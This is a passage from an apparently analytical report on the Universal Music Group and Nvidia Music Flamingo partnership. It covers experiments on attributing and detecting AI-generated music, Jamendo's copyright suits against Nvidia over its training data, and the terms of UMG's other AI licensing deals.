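The comparison between the last two groups matters most, because if both beat the current system by the same amount, the improvement came from better metadata and the audio analysis was unnecessary. A fourth group could receive descriptions from a version of the model fine-tuned on UMG's recordings, to test whether the benefit justifies the extra copying.

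The companies should choose the main measure in advance. They could measure how often people save a song by an artist they had never played and return to it a month later. This would be better than counting clicks, which an attractive caption alone can raise. The service should report results separately for debut artists, different languages, and artists outside UMG, who might lose plays to UMG's artists.

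A large service could easily run such a test. If people save 2% of the unfamiliar songs they receive, the test would need roughly 220,000 recommendations per group to detect a 6% relative improvement, which is about what NetEase saw for new tracks. The real number would be higher because each listener receives many songs, and one person's choices tend to be alike. Finding enough debut artists would be harder, and the test would need many of them because a few breakout hits could otherwise decide the result.

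## Experiments on tracing and detecting AI-made music

UMG and Nvidia promised to protect artists' work and "ensure attribution", but named no method for doing either. Five kinds of tool could help, and they do quite different jobs:

| Method | Input | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio fingerprinting | A track and a database of known recordings | The matching recording, if there is one | The track imitates a recording without copying any of it |
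| Similarity search | A track and a catalog of songs | A list of the songs that sound most like it | Songs can sound alike when neither influenced the other |
| Training-data attribution | A generated track, the generator itself and its training songs | An influence score for every training song | Different methods give different scores, and nobody knows the right ones |
| Watermarking | A track from a generator that marks its output | Whether the mark is there | The developer never added a mark, or an edit removed it |
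| AI-music detection | Any track | How likely it is that AI made it | Someone edited the track or used an unfamiliar generator |

### Fingerprints of known recordings

An audio fingerprint is a compact summary of one recording, usually based on the timing and pitch of its strongest frequencies. Software compares the fingerprint of an unknown track with a database and returns the match. The method copes well with noise, so apps can use it to identify a song playing in a bar.

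Fingerprinting suits the recording right because it matches the captured sounds, but it is much less useful against imitations. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) recount in *ARIA* that in January 2026 the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify, under her name. Someone had made them from her YouTube videos. The covers were new audio, so a fingerprint of the originals would probably not have matched them. But the same fakes reappeared several times under different listings, despite weeks of complaints, and a fingerprint of the first fake could have caught identical copies.

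Udio works with Audible Magic, an audio identification company, to fingerprint tracks as it generates them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*. A streaming service with access to those fingerprints could use them to recognize a track as Udio's, but not to learn anything about the songs Udio's model was trained on.

### Searching for songs that sound alike

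Similarity search can find imitations. An encoder converts each song into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the song sounds, and the software ranks the catalog by how close each song's embedding is to the AI track's. The search does not need access to the generator, so UMG could run it on tracks from a company that refuses to cooperate.

Testing this is difficult because with an ordinary generator nobody knows which songs the search ought to find. Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, got around the problem by fine-tuning three open music generators on a handful of chosen clips, between one and six at a time. This gave them 648 models and 95,456 generated samples with known sources. They hid the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones and checked how many of them came up in the top ten. The table gives averages over four encoders and the three generators:

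| What the source clips had in common | Share of source clips in the top ten |
|---|---|
| An instrument | 46.5% |
| A musician | 30.5% |
| A melody | 23.9% |
| A genre | 10.1% |

The best encoder, a version of MERT, averaged 39.7%, and extra training for the task raised that to 44.1%. These results are far better than chance, which would be well under 0.1%, but still too low to use for dividing money, especially for musicians, the case that Yu and Liu consider the most common in real disputes.

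The choice of generator mattered just as much. The search found 48.7% of the sources for Stable Audio Open but 14.0% for AudioLDM2, possibly because Stable Audio Open's output is closer to its training clips and therefore easier to trace.

Commercial generators would probably be harder still, because a company like Suno trains on millions of recordings. When Yu and Liu doubled the number of clips per model from three to six, the average fell from 30.9% to 21.0%.

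The encoder also determines what counts as similar. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar compared the rankings of three encoders with measurements of rhythm, harmony and timbre (the character of a sound). MERT's rankings followed timbre very closely and harmony fairly closely. The rankings from CLEWS, which was trained to recognize cover versions, followed none of the three closely. A label could therefore change which artists appear in the results by switching encoders, without changing the generator or its training songs.

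### Estimating influence from inside the generator

Retraining a generator without each song in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate each song's influence with shortcuts.

One family of methods compares gradients. A gradient is the set of small adjustments to a model's parameters that would make it better at reproducing a given piece of audio. If a training song and a generated track call for similar adjustments, training on the song probably made the track more likely. The simplest score multiplies the two sets of adjustments, parameter by parameter, and adds up the results:

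influence score = gradient of the training song · gradient of the generated track

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the adjustments for the generated track are (3, 1). A training song with adjustments of (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A song with adjustments of (−1, 2) scores −1, which means training on it made the track slightly less likely. Real generators have at least hundreds of millions of parameters, so the methods compress the gradients, which each method weights differently.

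Attribution methods often rank the same songs highest for almost every output. Han, Panahi and Tatar tested four gradient methods for tracing outputs to training songs on a three-stage music generator, using 7,148 outputs for each stage. With one of them, TRAK, the average correlation between the scores for different outputs was 0.08 at the first stage, so the rankings differed from one output to the next. At the second stage it was 0.99. A royalty system using the second-stage scores would pay for nearly the same songs whatever a user generated.

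The most thorough test so far came out in November 2026. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, each in two sizes, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. They generated 480 pieces with each model and scored every segment's influence on every piece. Then they split each score into three parts:

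- **Global:** the segment's average influence on all 480 pieces
- **Group:** its additional influence on a cluster of pieces with similar scores
- **Specific:** whatever is left for the individual piece

The global part accounted for between 1% and 65% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method and the model, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. The clusters were only weakly related to genre, so a company could not easily explain to musicians why their songs had earned money from one group of outputs and not another.

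To test the scores, the team removed the 3,000 highest-scoring segments, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained without 3,000 random segments. On average, the generated pieces became less likely without the high-scoring segments, at all three levels and in all four models. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real influence, but the effects were small. For individual pieces, the model's probability for each unit of audio fell by roughly 0.3% to 2.3% more than it did for comparable pieces. The team also removed a tenth of the training data at a time, whereas a royalty system has to calculate a figure for a single song.

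### Unlearning a generated track

Another approach is to make the generator forget. Researchers at Sony AI, part of the group that owns UMG's rival Sony Music, applied it to music in Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*. It works backwards from the output:

1. Take a trained generator and one track that it produced.
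2. Adjust the generator so that it gets worse at producing that track, while limiting the damage to everything else it has learned.
3. Measure how well the adjusted generator can still reconstruct each training song.
4. Give the highest scores to the songs it now reconstructs worst compared with before.

The score for each training song is:

influence = loss after unlearning − loss before unlearning

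The loss is the generator's error in reconstructing the song. The team has to adjust the generator only once per output, because the generator unlearns that one output instead of each training song.

Choi and colleagues trained their generator on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music. As a first check, they made it forget 40 of those tracks, one at a time. With the right settings, the forgotten track ranked first among the 115,000 every time. With the wrong settings, its average rank was about 6,600, because the generator was mostly forgetting the silence that pads out short tracks. The check shows that the method can find the source of an exact duplicate, but not that it can divide credit among thousands of songs that each had a slight influence.

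For that harder case there was no correct answer to compare with, so the team generated 16 tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods. A correlation of 1 would mean full agreement:

| Other method | Uses the generator's internals? | Correlation with unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.56 |
| CLAP similarity | No | 0.46 |
| CLEWS similarity | No | 0.32 |
| RPS | Yes | 0.11 |

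The methods clearly disagree about which songs matter, and the experiment cannot show which of them is closest to the truth.

Unlearning is also expensive. Scoring all the training songs for one generated track took about five hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) put the cost at about $250 per track with rented chips. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of training songs, a generator trained on three million songs would cost about $6,500 per track, which few generated tracks will ever earn.

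Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, a newer paper from the same laboratory, that current methods "lack reliability and robustness". Their improved version of unlearning clearly beat existing methods on three collections of images, but they did not test it on music. They also retrained an image generator from scratch after randomly removing 40% of its training data, and it produced strikingly similar pictures from the same starting noise. If music generators behave like this, most songs could be removed individually with almost no effect. Measurement noise could then determine payments based strictly on each song's individual influence.

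*No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested existing unlearning methods on generators that turn text into music. The methods didn't work when applied directly, and they made the generators worse at everything else. If unlearning did work, it might let an artist withdraw from a model that has already trained on their songs.

### One payment, three ways to split it

Suppose a service has $90 to share among three songs, A, B and C, for one generated synth-pop track. Song A is a synth-pop hit that sounds very like the output. Song B is an old soul record that sounds nothing like it, but from which the generator learned a lot about vocal phrasing. Song C is somewhere in between. The service could pay in proportion to similarity, or in proportion to the influence scores from unlearning:

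| Song | Similarity | Payment by similarity | Loss before and after unlearning | Influence | Payment by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | $45 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | $9 |
| B | 0.3 | $15 | 0.40 and 0.46 | 0.06 | $54 |
| C | 0.6 | $30 | 0.60 and 0.63 | 0.03 | $27 |

Song A gets half of the money under one method and a tenth under the other.

Now suppose the developer never trained the generator on song A. The song's similarity to the output is still 0.9, because that number comes only from comparing the two recordings. A service that pays by similarity would still send $45 to the song's owners, even though the song had no influence on the output, so similarity does not prove influence. A close resemblance may still matter in court as part of an infringement case, but that is a separate question from what the generator learned and from whom.

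The influence scores also need care because they include each song's average influence on everything the generator produces. Suppose that average is zero for song A, 0.05 for song B and 0.01 for song C. Most of B's score then has nothing to do with this track. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.01 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.02 for C, and the payments become $22.50, $22.50 and $45. Han and colleagues suggest that paying for the average part is closer to a general payment for training than to a royalty on any one output. Better software can't settle whether song B deserves that general payment, so the people writing the contract have to decide.

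These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the disagreement. Choi and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between unlearning and CLAP similarity, while in the example the two run in opposite directions. *Computational Copyright* (Deng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study that Han and colleagues discuss, found that similarity and influence matched poorly on average but agreed on the most influential training examples. It also found that some similar examples had negative influence, and it is unclear how a royalty system would handle those.

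Sony's technology gives scores for individual tracks, and Complete Music Update pointed out that turning those into percentages for artists would take much more research. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a more optimistic account, reporting that the technology could attribute, for example, 30% of a generated track to the Beatles and 10% to Queen.

### Watermarks

A watermark is an inaudible signal that a developer adds to a generator's output and a matching program can later detect. Unlike a fingerprint, it is embedded in the audio, so a service can check for it without a database of every track the generator has made.

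Watermarks depend on the developer's cooperation. Anyone who downloads an open generator can usually switch the watermark off, so a track without one could come from a person or from an unmarked generator. The watermark also has to survive later changes to the file. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* describes research on how well audio authentication methods hold up after ordinary changes such as compression and file conversion. For UMG, watermarks would be most useful on the output of tools from its own incubator and its licensed partners, where it can insist on them, but they would do little against people who upload AI slop in bulk.

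### Detectors and edited audio

Detecting AI-made music doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Many generators convert a compressed form of the sound into audio, which leaves faint peaks at fixed frequencies. These frequencies depend on the generator's design, not the music it was trained on, so a detector can check for the pattern of peaks regardless of the song.

If a generator leaves peaks in a track's spectrum at 8 and 11.2 kilohertz, playing the track 10% faster moves them to 8.8 and 12.32 kilohertz, where a simple detector doesn't check. The ratio between the peaks stays at 1.4, so on a logarithmic scale the whole pattern shifts without changing shape. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a project that included two Deezer researchers, uses this property in a detector that tries the pattern at every position and keeps the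 best match.

They tested it on 10,000 tracks, half from version 5 of Suno and half by human musicians. The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of AI tracks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1:

| Training audio | Test audio | Earlier detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
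| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

The earlier detector's score of 0.008 means it caught about four of every 1,000 AI tracks after someone changed their speed. Free software can do this in seconds, and people also do it for innocent reasons, such as to fit a song to a TikTok video.

The new detector solves that problem, but shifting a track's pitch without changing its length still cut the F1 score to 0.279, which corresponds to catching about one AI track in six. The team didn't test equalization or compression, and it warns that the detector has to be retrained for each new generator, although this takes less than five minutes. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin had already tested a different detector on audio with shifted pitch, added reverb, noise and other common edits. Dugelay and colleagues report that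 its accuracy under pitch shifting was between 1% and 3%.

The version of the new detector trained on speed-changed tracks wrongly flagged roughly one in 200 unaltered human tracks as AI-made. At that rate, a service that receives 95,000 human tracks a day would wrongly flag about 475 of them. Dugelay and colleagues therefore want people to review the results before a service acts on them. They also warn that a yes-or-no verdict could be unfair to musicians who use AI for part of a song. These may include some UMG artists if they release music made with the incubator's tools.

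### What Deezer has found

Deezer has used a detector for AI-made music on its service since the beginning of 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. By then Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations and tagged over 14 million albums. It plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets listeners remove AI music from their search results.

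People hardly listen to AI-made music. AI tracks make up 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If both figures held together, genuine listening to AI tracks would be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. This suggests that the more immediate threat to UMG is fraud, which takes money out of the pool that services share among musicians. A detector can help reduce fraud without tracing which musicians influenced a track.

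Deezer's figures cover only the tracks its tool recognizes. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the tool could detect songs only from certain generators and that people could get around it, so the true number of AI uploads is probably higher. Listeners also struggle to identify AI music. In a survey described in Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one real one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, only 3% passed, compared with the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin for each song.

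Deezer licenses its detector to other companies in the music industry, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry, Deezer now*.

### What UMG and the Maryland team have

UMG's existing partner for this work is SoundPatrol, a research lab that originated at Stanford University. In September 2025, UMG and Sony Music each announced that they would use its technology. SoundPatrol calls its method "neural fingerprinting", but it relies on embeddings, which makes it closer to similarity search than to ordinary fingerprinting. The company says the method identifies the "influence" of human-made music on AI tracks. Embeddings can only show resemblance, so UMG would need other evidence, such as a developer's training records, to show that a generator had learned from a particular song.

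The Maryland researchers are at a much earlier stage. In spring 2026 they were still discussing ideas, according to the University of Maryland. One was to detect AI-generated music by its typical traits, and the other was to find the protected songs it lifts from. The second sounds more like similarity search than influence estimation, since lifting from a song implies that part of the song is recognizable in the result.

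Music Flamingo currently does neither of these things. It outputs text, so it could describe both an AI track and a Taylor Swift single as bright synth-pop in F major, but that description would fit many other songs. Nvidia could reuse its encoder for similarity search, but the encoder was better at identifying genre than key, and genre was the hardest kind of source to trace in Yu and Liu's test. Estimating influence would require access to the generator that made the track and the songs used to train it. Music Flamingo can't provide either, so UMG would have to get them from the companies that build the generators.

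## Court filings and datasets on where Nvidia's training music came from

Estimating how much a song influenced a model requires a list of the songs it trained on, and Nvidia has published only part of that list for Music Flamingo. This makes it hard to judge the companies' promise to respect copyright. Jamendo, a music licensing platform, is in court with Nvidia in California and Belgium over music that it says Nvidia used to train earlier models.

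### What the Music Flamingo paper discloses

In the paper's ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues write that their experiments rely on "publicly available datasets and/or content licensed for research use". Because of the "and/or", this could be true even if the team had no licence for most of the songs, since a recording can be publicly available, on YouTube for example, without anyone having permission to copy it. In a later paragraph on privacy, the team makes the stronger claim that it used "only public research datasets".

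That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The paper's list of training data includes older research collections with the hours of audio for each, such as 861 hours for FMA, a collection of freely available music. It gives no hours for the largest set of music examples, the team's own MF-Skills. The team writes that it collected about three million full-length songs from "diverse sources", and a chart shows their genres and cultures but not where the recordings came from. The named collections are too small to have supplied all of those songs.

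The Million Song Dataset, released in 2011, contains data about a million songs but no recordings. Ghosh and colleagues list more than 15,000 hours of audio for the captions based on it, so someone must have obtained the recordings elsewhere. They write in their reproducibility statement that the paper provides its "dataset sources", but it doesn't provide them for MF-Skills.

This doesn't show that Nvidia copied anything unlawfully. The team may have had licences that it did not describe, and fair use may cover some unlicensed copying. But a research licence might not cover what the companies now plan. If Nvidia obtained recordings for research use only, building a commercial discovery service on the same model could breach those terms.

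### Jamendo's dataset and its terms

The dispute with Jamendo concerns a much smaller collection with a well-documented origin. Jamendo is based in Luxembourg and belongs to the Belgian company Winamp Group. It manages over 800,000 tracks for personal use and another 300,000 for commercial use, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian company sues Nvidia for training AI on its music catalog*.

Around 2019, Jamendo and the Music Technology Group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona released the MTG-Jamendo dataset, which researchers use to train software that labels music. It contains over 55,000 full-length tracks, with 195 tags for genre, instrument and mood. *A Survey of Foundation Models for Music Understanding* (2024) reports a total length of 3,777 hours and notes that the uploaders supplied the tags.

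The dataset's tracks and metadata are licensed separately. Each track has a Creative Commons licence chosen by the artist, which lets anyone copy it under certain conditions. Only some of these licences allow commercial use. The tags and other metadata have a non-commercial licence. According to Music Business Worldwide, the documentation also requires "prior written authorization from Jamendo S.A." for any use beyond non-commercial research. An artist may therefore have allowed commercial use that Jamendo's notice appears to forbid.

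Jamendo alleges that Nvidia trained two models, Audio Flamingo and Fugatto, on the dataset. Nvidia introduced Fugatto, which generates audio, in November 2024 as "a Swiss Army knife for sound". According to the complaint, Nvidia described its training data as "exclusively comprised of open source data". Jamendo responds that a dataset that is free to download is not necessarily free to use for every purpose.

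### From failed talks to two lawsuits

The main dates come from Winamp Group (2026), Music Business Worldwide and PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026), a summary of the latest complaint on a site that tracks AI copyright cases:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 to June 2025 | Jamendo seeks a licensing deal with Nvidia, without success |
| September 2025 | Jamendo sends invoices, and Nvidia denies that the two ever had a contract |
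| June 11, 2026 | A court in Ghent confirms that it can hear Jamendo's claim against Nvidia's Belgian subsidiary |
| June 22, 2026 | Jamendo sues Nvidia in federal court in California |
| October 9, 2026 | Jamendo withdraws the California suit |
| October 12, 2026 | Jamendo files a new suit in the same court |
| June 24, 2027 | Scheduled date for oral pleadings in Ghent |

Jamendo's accounts of how the dispute began don't quite match. In March 2025, Jamendo (2025) announced that its community had alerted it at the end of 2024. But the complaint dates the discovery to March 2024, according to IT之家's Chinese report *英伟达被诉未经授权用数万首音乐训练AI模型* (2026). The discrepancy may not matter much, because both dates are less than three years before the suit, within the US time limit for copyright claims. By July 2025, Jamendo (2025) had made Nvidia a formal licensing proposal, but the two had not reached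 an agreement.

The invoice charged €289 for each of 55,600 tracks, or about €16.1 million. Late-payment interest brings the total to €17.8 million (about $20 million), the minimum Jamendo now claims in California. Nvidia earns roughly that much in 23 minutes at the rate of its latest quarter. The price per track could matter more than the total, because three million songs at that price would cost about €867 million. But Jamendo set the price itself, and Nvidia never agreed to it.

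In Belgium, Jamendo is trying to collect payment on the invoice. The Ghent Enterprise Court rejected the procedural objections of Nvidia's subsidiary and set a timetable, with written submissions due between the end of 2026 and early 2027. The court has not decided whether Nvidia used the music unlawfully or owes anything. The subsidiary still disputes that the invoice is valid.

Jamendo has replaced its California case against Nvidia with a new one. In early September, the French financial site ABC Bourse's *Winamp Group accélère ses actions aux États-Unis contre NVIDIA* (2026) reported that Jamendo had served Nvidia with an amended complaint and expected a first hearing on January 12, 2027. Jamendo then withdrew that case. The new one also covers the larger Jamendo Database, which Jamendo registered with the US Copyright Office on July 10, after it first sued, and this may be one reason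 it started again.

Jamendo has a commercial interest in the outcome. It told investors in September that it had identified six other technology companies that used its content, and that its priority was to find commercial solutions, including licences for future use. Jamendo licenses music on behalf of independent artists, but a payment from Nvidia would go to Jamendo first, and Jamendo has not said publicly how much the artists would get.

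### The six counts

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA hit with 8th copyright suit* (2026), a blog on AI litigation, lists six counts in the June complaint, and the October version has the same number:

| Count | Jamendo's claim | What the court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the dataset | Nvidia copied Jamendo's selection and arrangement of tracks and tags | Whether they were creative enough, and whether Nvidia copied them |
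| Copyright in the music | Nvidia copied compositions and recordings for which Jamendo holds exclusive commercial rights | Which tracks those are, and whether the copying was fair use |
| Breach of the Creative Commons licence | Nvidia used non-commercial material commercially | Whether a company's published research is commercial use |
| Breach of Jamendo's terms of use | Nvidia broke the rules of the site | Whether Nvidia ever agreed to them |
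| Unjust enrichment | Nvidia profited from data it should have paid for | Whether this is just the copyright claim under another name |
| Unfair competition under California law | Nvidia cut its costs and sped up its research by not licensing the data | The same |

Nvidia's strongest general defence is fair use, because it could defeat more than one count. Creative Commons licences do not restrict uses that the law already permits, so if training Audio Flamingo was fair use, the licence's ban on commercial use would not apply. Jamendo's site terms could still matter, but only if Jamendo shows that Nvidia accepted them. The last two counts may also fail, because federal copyright law often overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights.

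Fair use may be easier to argue for Audio Flamingo, which produces text, than for Fugatto, whose audio could compete with the tracks Jamendo licenses. A court could therefore rule differently on each model's use of the same 55,000 tracks.

Jamendo also asks for an injunction and the destruction of copies. As an alternative to its actual losses and Nvidia's profits, it seeks statutory damages, which US courts can award without proof of loss. The maximum is $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. An award of more than $8 billion, the maximum for 55,000 works, is very unlikely. US law generally bars statutory damages for a published work if the infringement began before the owner registered it, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. Jamendo released the dataset around 2019 and registered it on June 17, 2026. The law also treats all parts of a compilation as a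 single work when calculating these damages.

### Copyright in a collection

The central claim in the US case is that the MTG-Jamendo dataset has its own copyright as a compilation, separate from the rights in each song. This helps Jamendo because it can sue over individual tracks only where it holds exclusive rights, while the compilation claim covers the whole dataset.

Copyright does not protect facts, but it can protect an original selection and arrangement of them. The US Supreme Court set the standard in 1991 in *Feist*, a case about a telephone directory. The court held that the work of compiling the listings was not enough for copyright, and that listing names alphabetically was too mechanical to count as creative. A list of every track uploaded to Jamendo in 2018, in order of upload, would probably fail for the same reason. If a teacher picked 100 of those tracks to illustrate different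 rhythms and grouped them by difficulty, copyright would probably protect the selection and grouping, but the teacher would still have no rights in the songs.

MTG-Jamendo falls between these two examples. Jamendo argues that its curation and tagging were creative enough. But uploaders supplied the tags, so Jamendo would have to rely on decisions about which tracks and tags to include and how to organize them. If the university's researchers made those decisions, Jamendo would also need to show that it owns the rights in their work.

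A US registration certificate counts as initial proof of a valid copyright only if the owner registered within five years of publication. Jamendo registered after about seven years, so a judge would decide how much weight to give its certificate.

Even a valid compilation copyright covers only the selection and arrangement of the tracks, so copying a few of them would not infringe it. If Nvidia downloaded the entire dataset, it copied both, which favors Jamendo. But the Audio Flamingo team then mixed the tracks with other collections, and the finished model doesn't contain a list of them. Nvidia could argue that it wanted the sounds and the tags, not Jamendo's way of organizing them.

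Jamendo made a similar claim against the music generator Suno over the same dataset. Its complaint listed "loss of control over its compilation" among the harms (Jamendo, 2026). Jamendo dropped the case on August 13 but kept the right to sue again, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno*. No court had ruled on the compilation claim by then.

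Nvidia has not yet set out a full defence in the California case. PayAuthors reported on October 17 that the company had not responded to the new complaint. Its known position, which it gave Jamendo when discussing the invoices, is that no contract existed between them. This answers the contract claims but not the copyright claims, because copyright applies without a contract.

### Whether Music Flamingo inherited Jamendo's music

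Jamendo's suit names Audio Flamingo and not Music Flamingo. The papers on the Flamingo models contain enough detail to trace part of the connection:

| Model | Use of MTG-Jamendo |
|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo, February 2024 | The paper lists it as training data |
| Audio Flamingo 2, March 2025 | The paper lists it as one of four sources for a set of 858,639 questions and answers |
| Audio Flamingo 3, July 2025 | The team reused that set in its own, larger collection of questions |
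| Music Flamingo, November 2025 | The paper does not name it, but the team retrained the base model on Audio Flamingo 3's data |

The first link has the strongest support, because *Audio Flamingo* (2024) lists MTG-Jamendo in a table of "all datasets used to train our model". Nvidia's researchers have therefore confirmed the basic fact behind Jamendo's claim about that model. The table gives a total of about 459,000 examples for MTG-Jamendo and three other music collections. Subtracting the sizes that Ghosh and colleagues later listed for the other three leaves about 55,000, so the team probably used roughly the whole dataset. The researchers did not concede that the use was commercial or broke any licence.

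MTG-Jamendo's link to Audio Flamingo 3 is indirect. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) describes turning MTG-Jamendo and other collections into questions that require a model to extract information from audio. The table of sources doesn't show how many of the 858,639 questions came from Jamendo's tracks. Goel and colleagues then included the whole set in AudioSkills-XL, the question collection for Audio Flamingo 3. They did not list MTG-Jamendo as training data for that model's encoder or as a source of the two million music questions they added.

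Music Flamingo therefore probably learned from some of Jamendo's music. Its first training stage reused Audio Flamingo 3's examples, and Ghosh and colleagues revised the music part of AudioSkills-XL for the later music training. They may have removed the Jamendo questions, but the paper does not mention it. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing a list of the tracks.

The same data can end up in later models. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the audio data for Nvidia's Audex reportedly followed that of Audio Flamingo 3 and Audio Flamingo Next, and Audio Flamingo Next used MF-Skills. If Nvidia lacked permission for some of the songs in MF-Skills, the problem would extend beyond Music Flamingo.

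A ruling against Nvidia over Audio Flamingo would not automatically apply to Music Flamingo. Jamendo would have to add the newer model to its case or sue again, and show what Nvidia copied to build it. But Jamendo would probably make many of the same arguments, and a settlement could cover both models.

### Nvidia's other training-data cases

Chat GPT Is Eating the World counts Jamendo's first US suit as the eighth copyright case against Nvidia over AI training. The other cases show how Nvidia defends itself, but they involve different material, and their claims are not evidence about Nvidia's training music.

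Law firm Akin Gump's *Familiar Copyright Allegations Made Against NVIDIA* (2024) reported that a group of authors sued Nvidia in March 2024. They alleged that Nvidia had trained its NeMo Megatron language models on Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 books. They later added claims that Nvidia had used pirate libraries and had given customers tools to download a dataset containing their books. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a law firm's note from May, describes Nvidia's request to dismiss parts of the case, namely the allegations about pirate libraries and file-sharing and the claims that it was liable for other people's infringement. The request did not target the original claim about the NeMo Megatron models.

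In October 2026, the two sides were still arguing about evidence. Nvidia's lawyers had disclosed another download, made after the parties' agreed evidence cutoff of July 1, 2024, according to PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026). Nvidia argued that this did not justify reopening the search for evidence.

Nvidia argues more broadly that copyright protects particular expression, not facts or data, and that training a model is fair use because it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose. It made this argument to journalists in August 2024, when reports appeared that it was downloading huge numbers of online videos. The argument is plausible for a model that describes music, but it is still necessary to know where the copies came from. In June 2025, a federal judge in the same California district ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair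 use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The missing source for Music Flamingo's three million songs therefore matters, because a developer can be liable for how it got the material even if the training was fair use.

YouTube creators have also sued Nvidia over its Cosmos video model. David Millette sued in 2024 for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, according to 404 Media. In November 2025, the owners of three channels accused Nvidia of bypassing technical protections to copy millions of videos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping* reports that they cite internal messages and allege that Nvidia reported downloading 38.5 million video addresses by May 2024. These addresses are only links, so the figure alone doesn't show how many videos Nvidia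 copied.

Published accounts of these suits do not mention Audio Flamingo, but the audio models also used material from YouTube. About 3.9 million of the 8 million audio-text pairs for Audio Flamingo 2's encoder came from YouTube-8M, a Google dataset that identifies videos but does not supply the original files. The team marked this set as one it had collected itself. Audio Flamingo 3's question dataset also drew on YouTube-8M, so Music Flamingo's base model was trained on it too. The papers do not state how the team obtained the audio or whether it had permission.

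### Why a deal with Universal would not settle earlier claims

UMG can license only the rights it controls, so it cannot waive claims over the copying of Jamendo's dataset, a Sony recording or an independent artist's song. If another company publishes a song that UMG recorded, that company could bring its own claim.

A set of three million songs probably includes some of UMG's. As part of the deal, UMG could have agreed not to sue over them, but neither company has announced such an agreement. A licence for future use would not by itself rule out a lawsuit, since Nvidia had finished training the published model before the deal. Nvidia would need permission from each owner of the other songs, or a legal exception such as fair use.

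Fine-tuning Music Flamingo on licensed music would not remove what it has already learned from the earlier recordings. If a court ordered Nvidia to remove some of them, the reliable way to comply would be to retrain from a version that predates the disputed data. Jamendo's request to destroy copies may not extend to trained models, but UMG has good reason to ask Nvidia who would pay if it did.

The companies could avoid much of this risk by training a new model only on music they have permission to use. UMG's catalog would be a good start, though they would still need other publishers' consent for many songs. But in January they announced an extension of Music Flamingo instead of a new model.

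## How Universal's AI contracts handle consent and payment

To train a model on UMG's catalog, Nvidia would need permission from UMG and in some cases from artists, songwriters or other publishers. The contract between the two companies is private, but UMG has announced agreements with other AI companies. The published terms of those agreements give a fair idea of when UMG lets artists choose whether to participate, but very little information about what it pays them.

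### Seven other agreements

| Partner | Product | Use of the catalog | Opt-in rule | Payment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udio (October 2025) | Subscription service for making, changing and streaming music | Training and remixing | Artists opt in, according to press reports | Settlement and licence fees, amounts secret | Promised for 2026, launch unconfirmed |
| Stability AI (October 2025) | Creation tools for professionals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No product by March, later status unclear |
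| KLAY (November 2025) | Streaming service with tools for remaking songs | Training | Not stated | Not stated | No product by March, later status unclear |
| Splice (December 2025) | AI tools for making music | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No product by March, later status unclear |
| Spotify (May 2026) | Tool for AI covers and remixes | Fans rework existing songs | Each artist decides | Royalties on remixes, no rates given | Launch planned for early 2027 |
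| Hook (August 2026) | App for remixing short clips | Fans rework existing recordings | Permissions by song and feature | Income from remixes, no rates given | App running since 2024 |
| ElevenLabs (September 2026) | Platform for remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" | Fans rework existing songs | "Participating" artists | "Fairly compensated", no figures | In development |

Many of the gaps are in the rows for Stability AI, KLAY and Splice, which Music Business Worldwide described in one line each. The KLAY row relies on a Particle News digest, *Warner settles with Udio as all three majors license AI startup Klay*, which reports that KLAY was the first AI music company to get licences from Universal, Sony and Warner.

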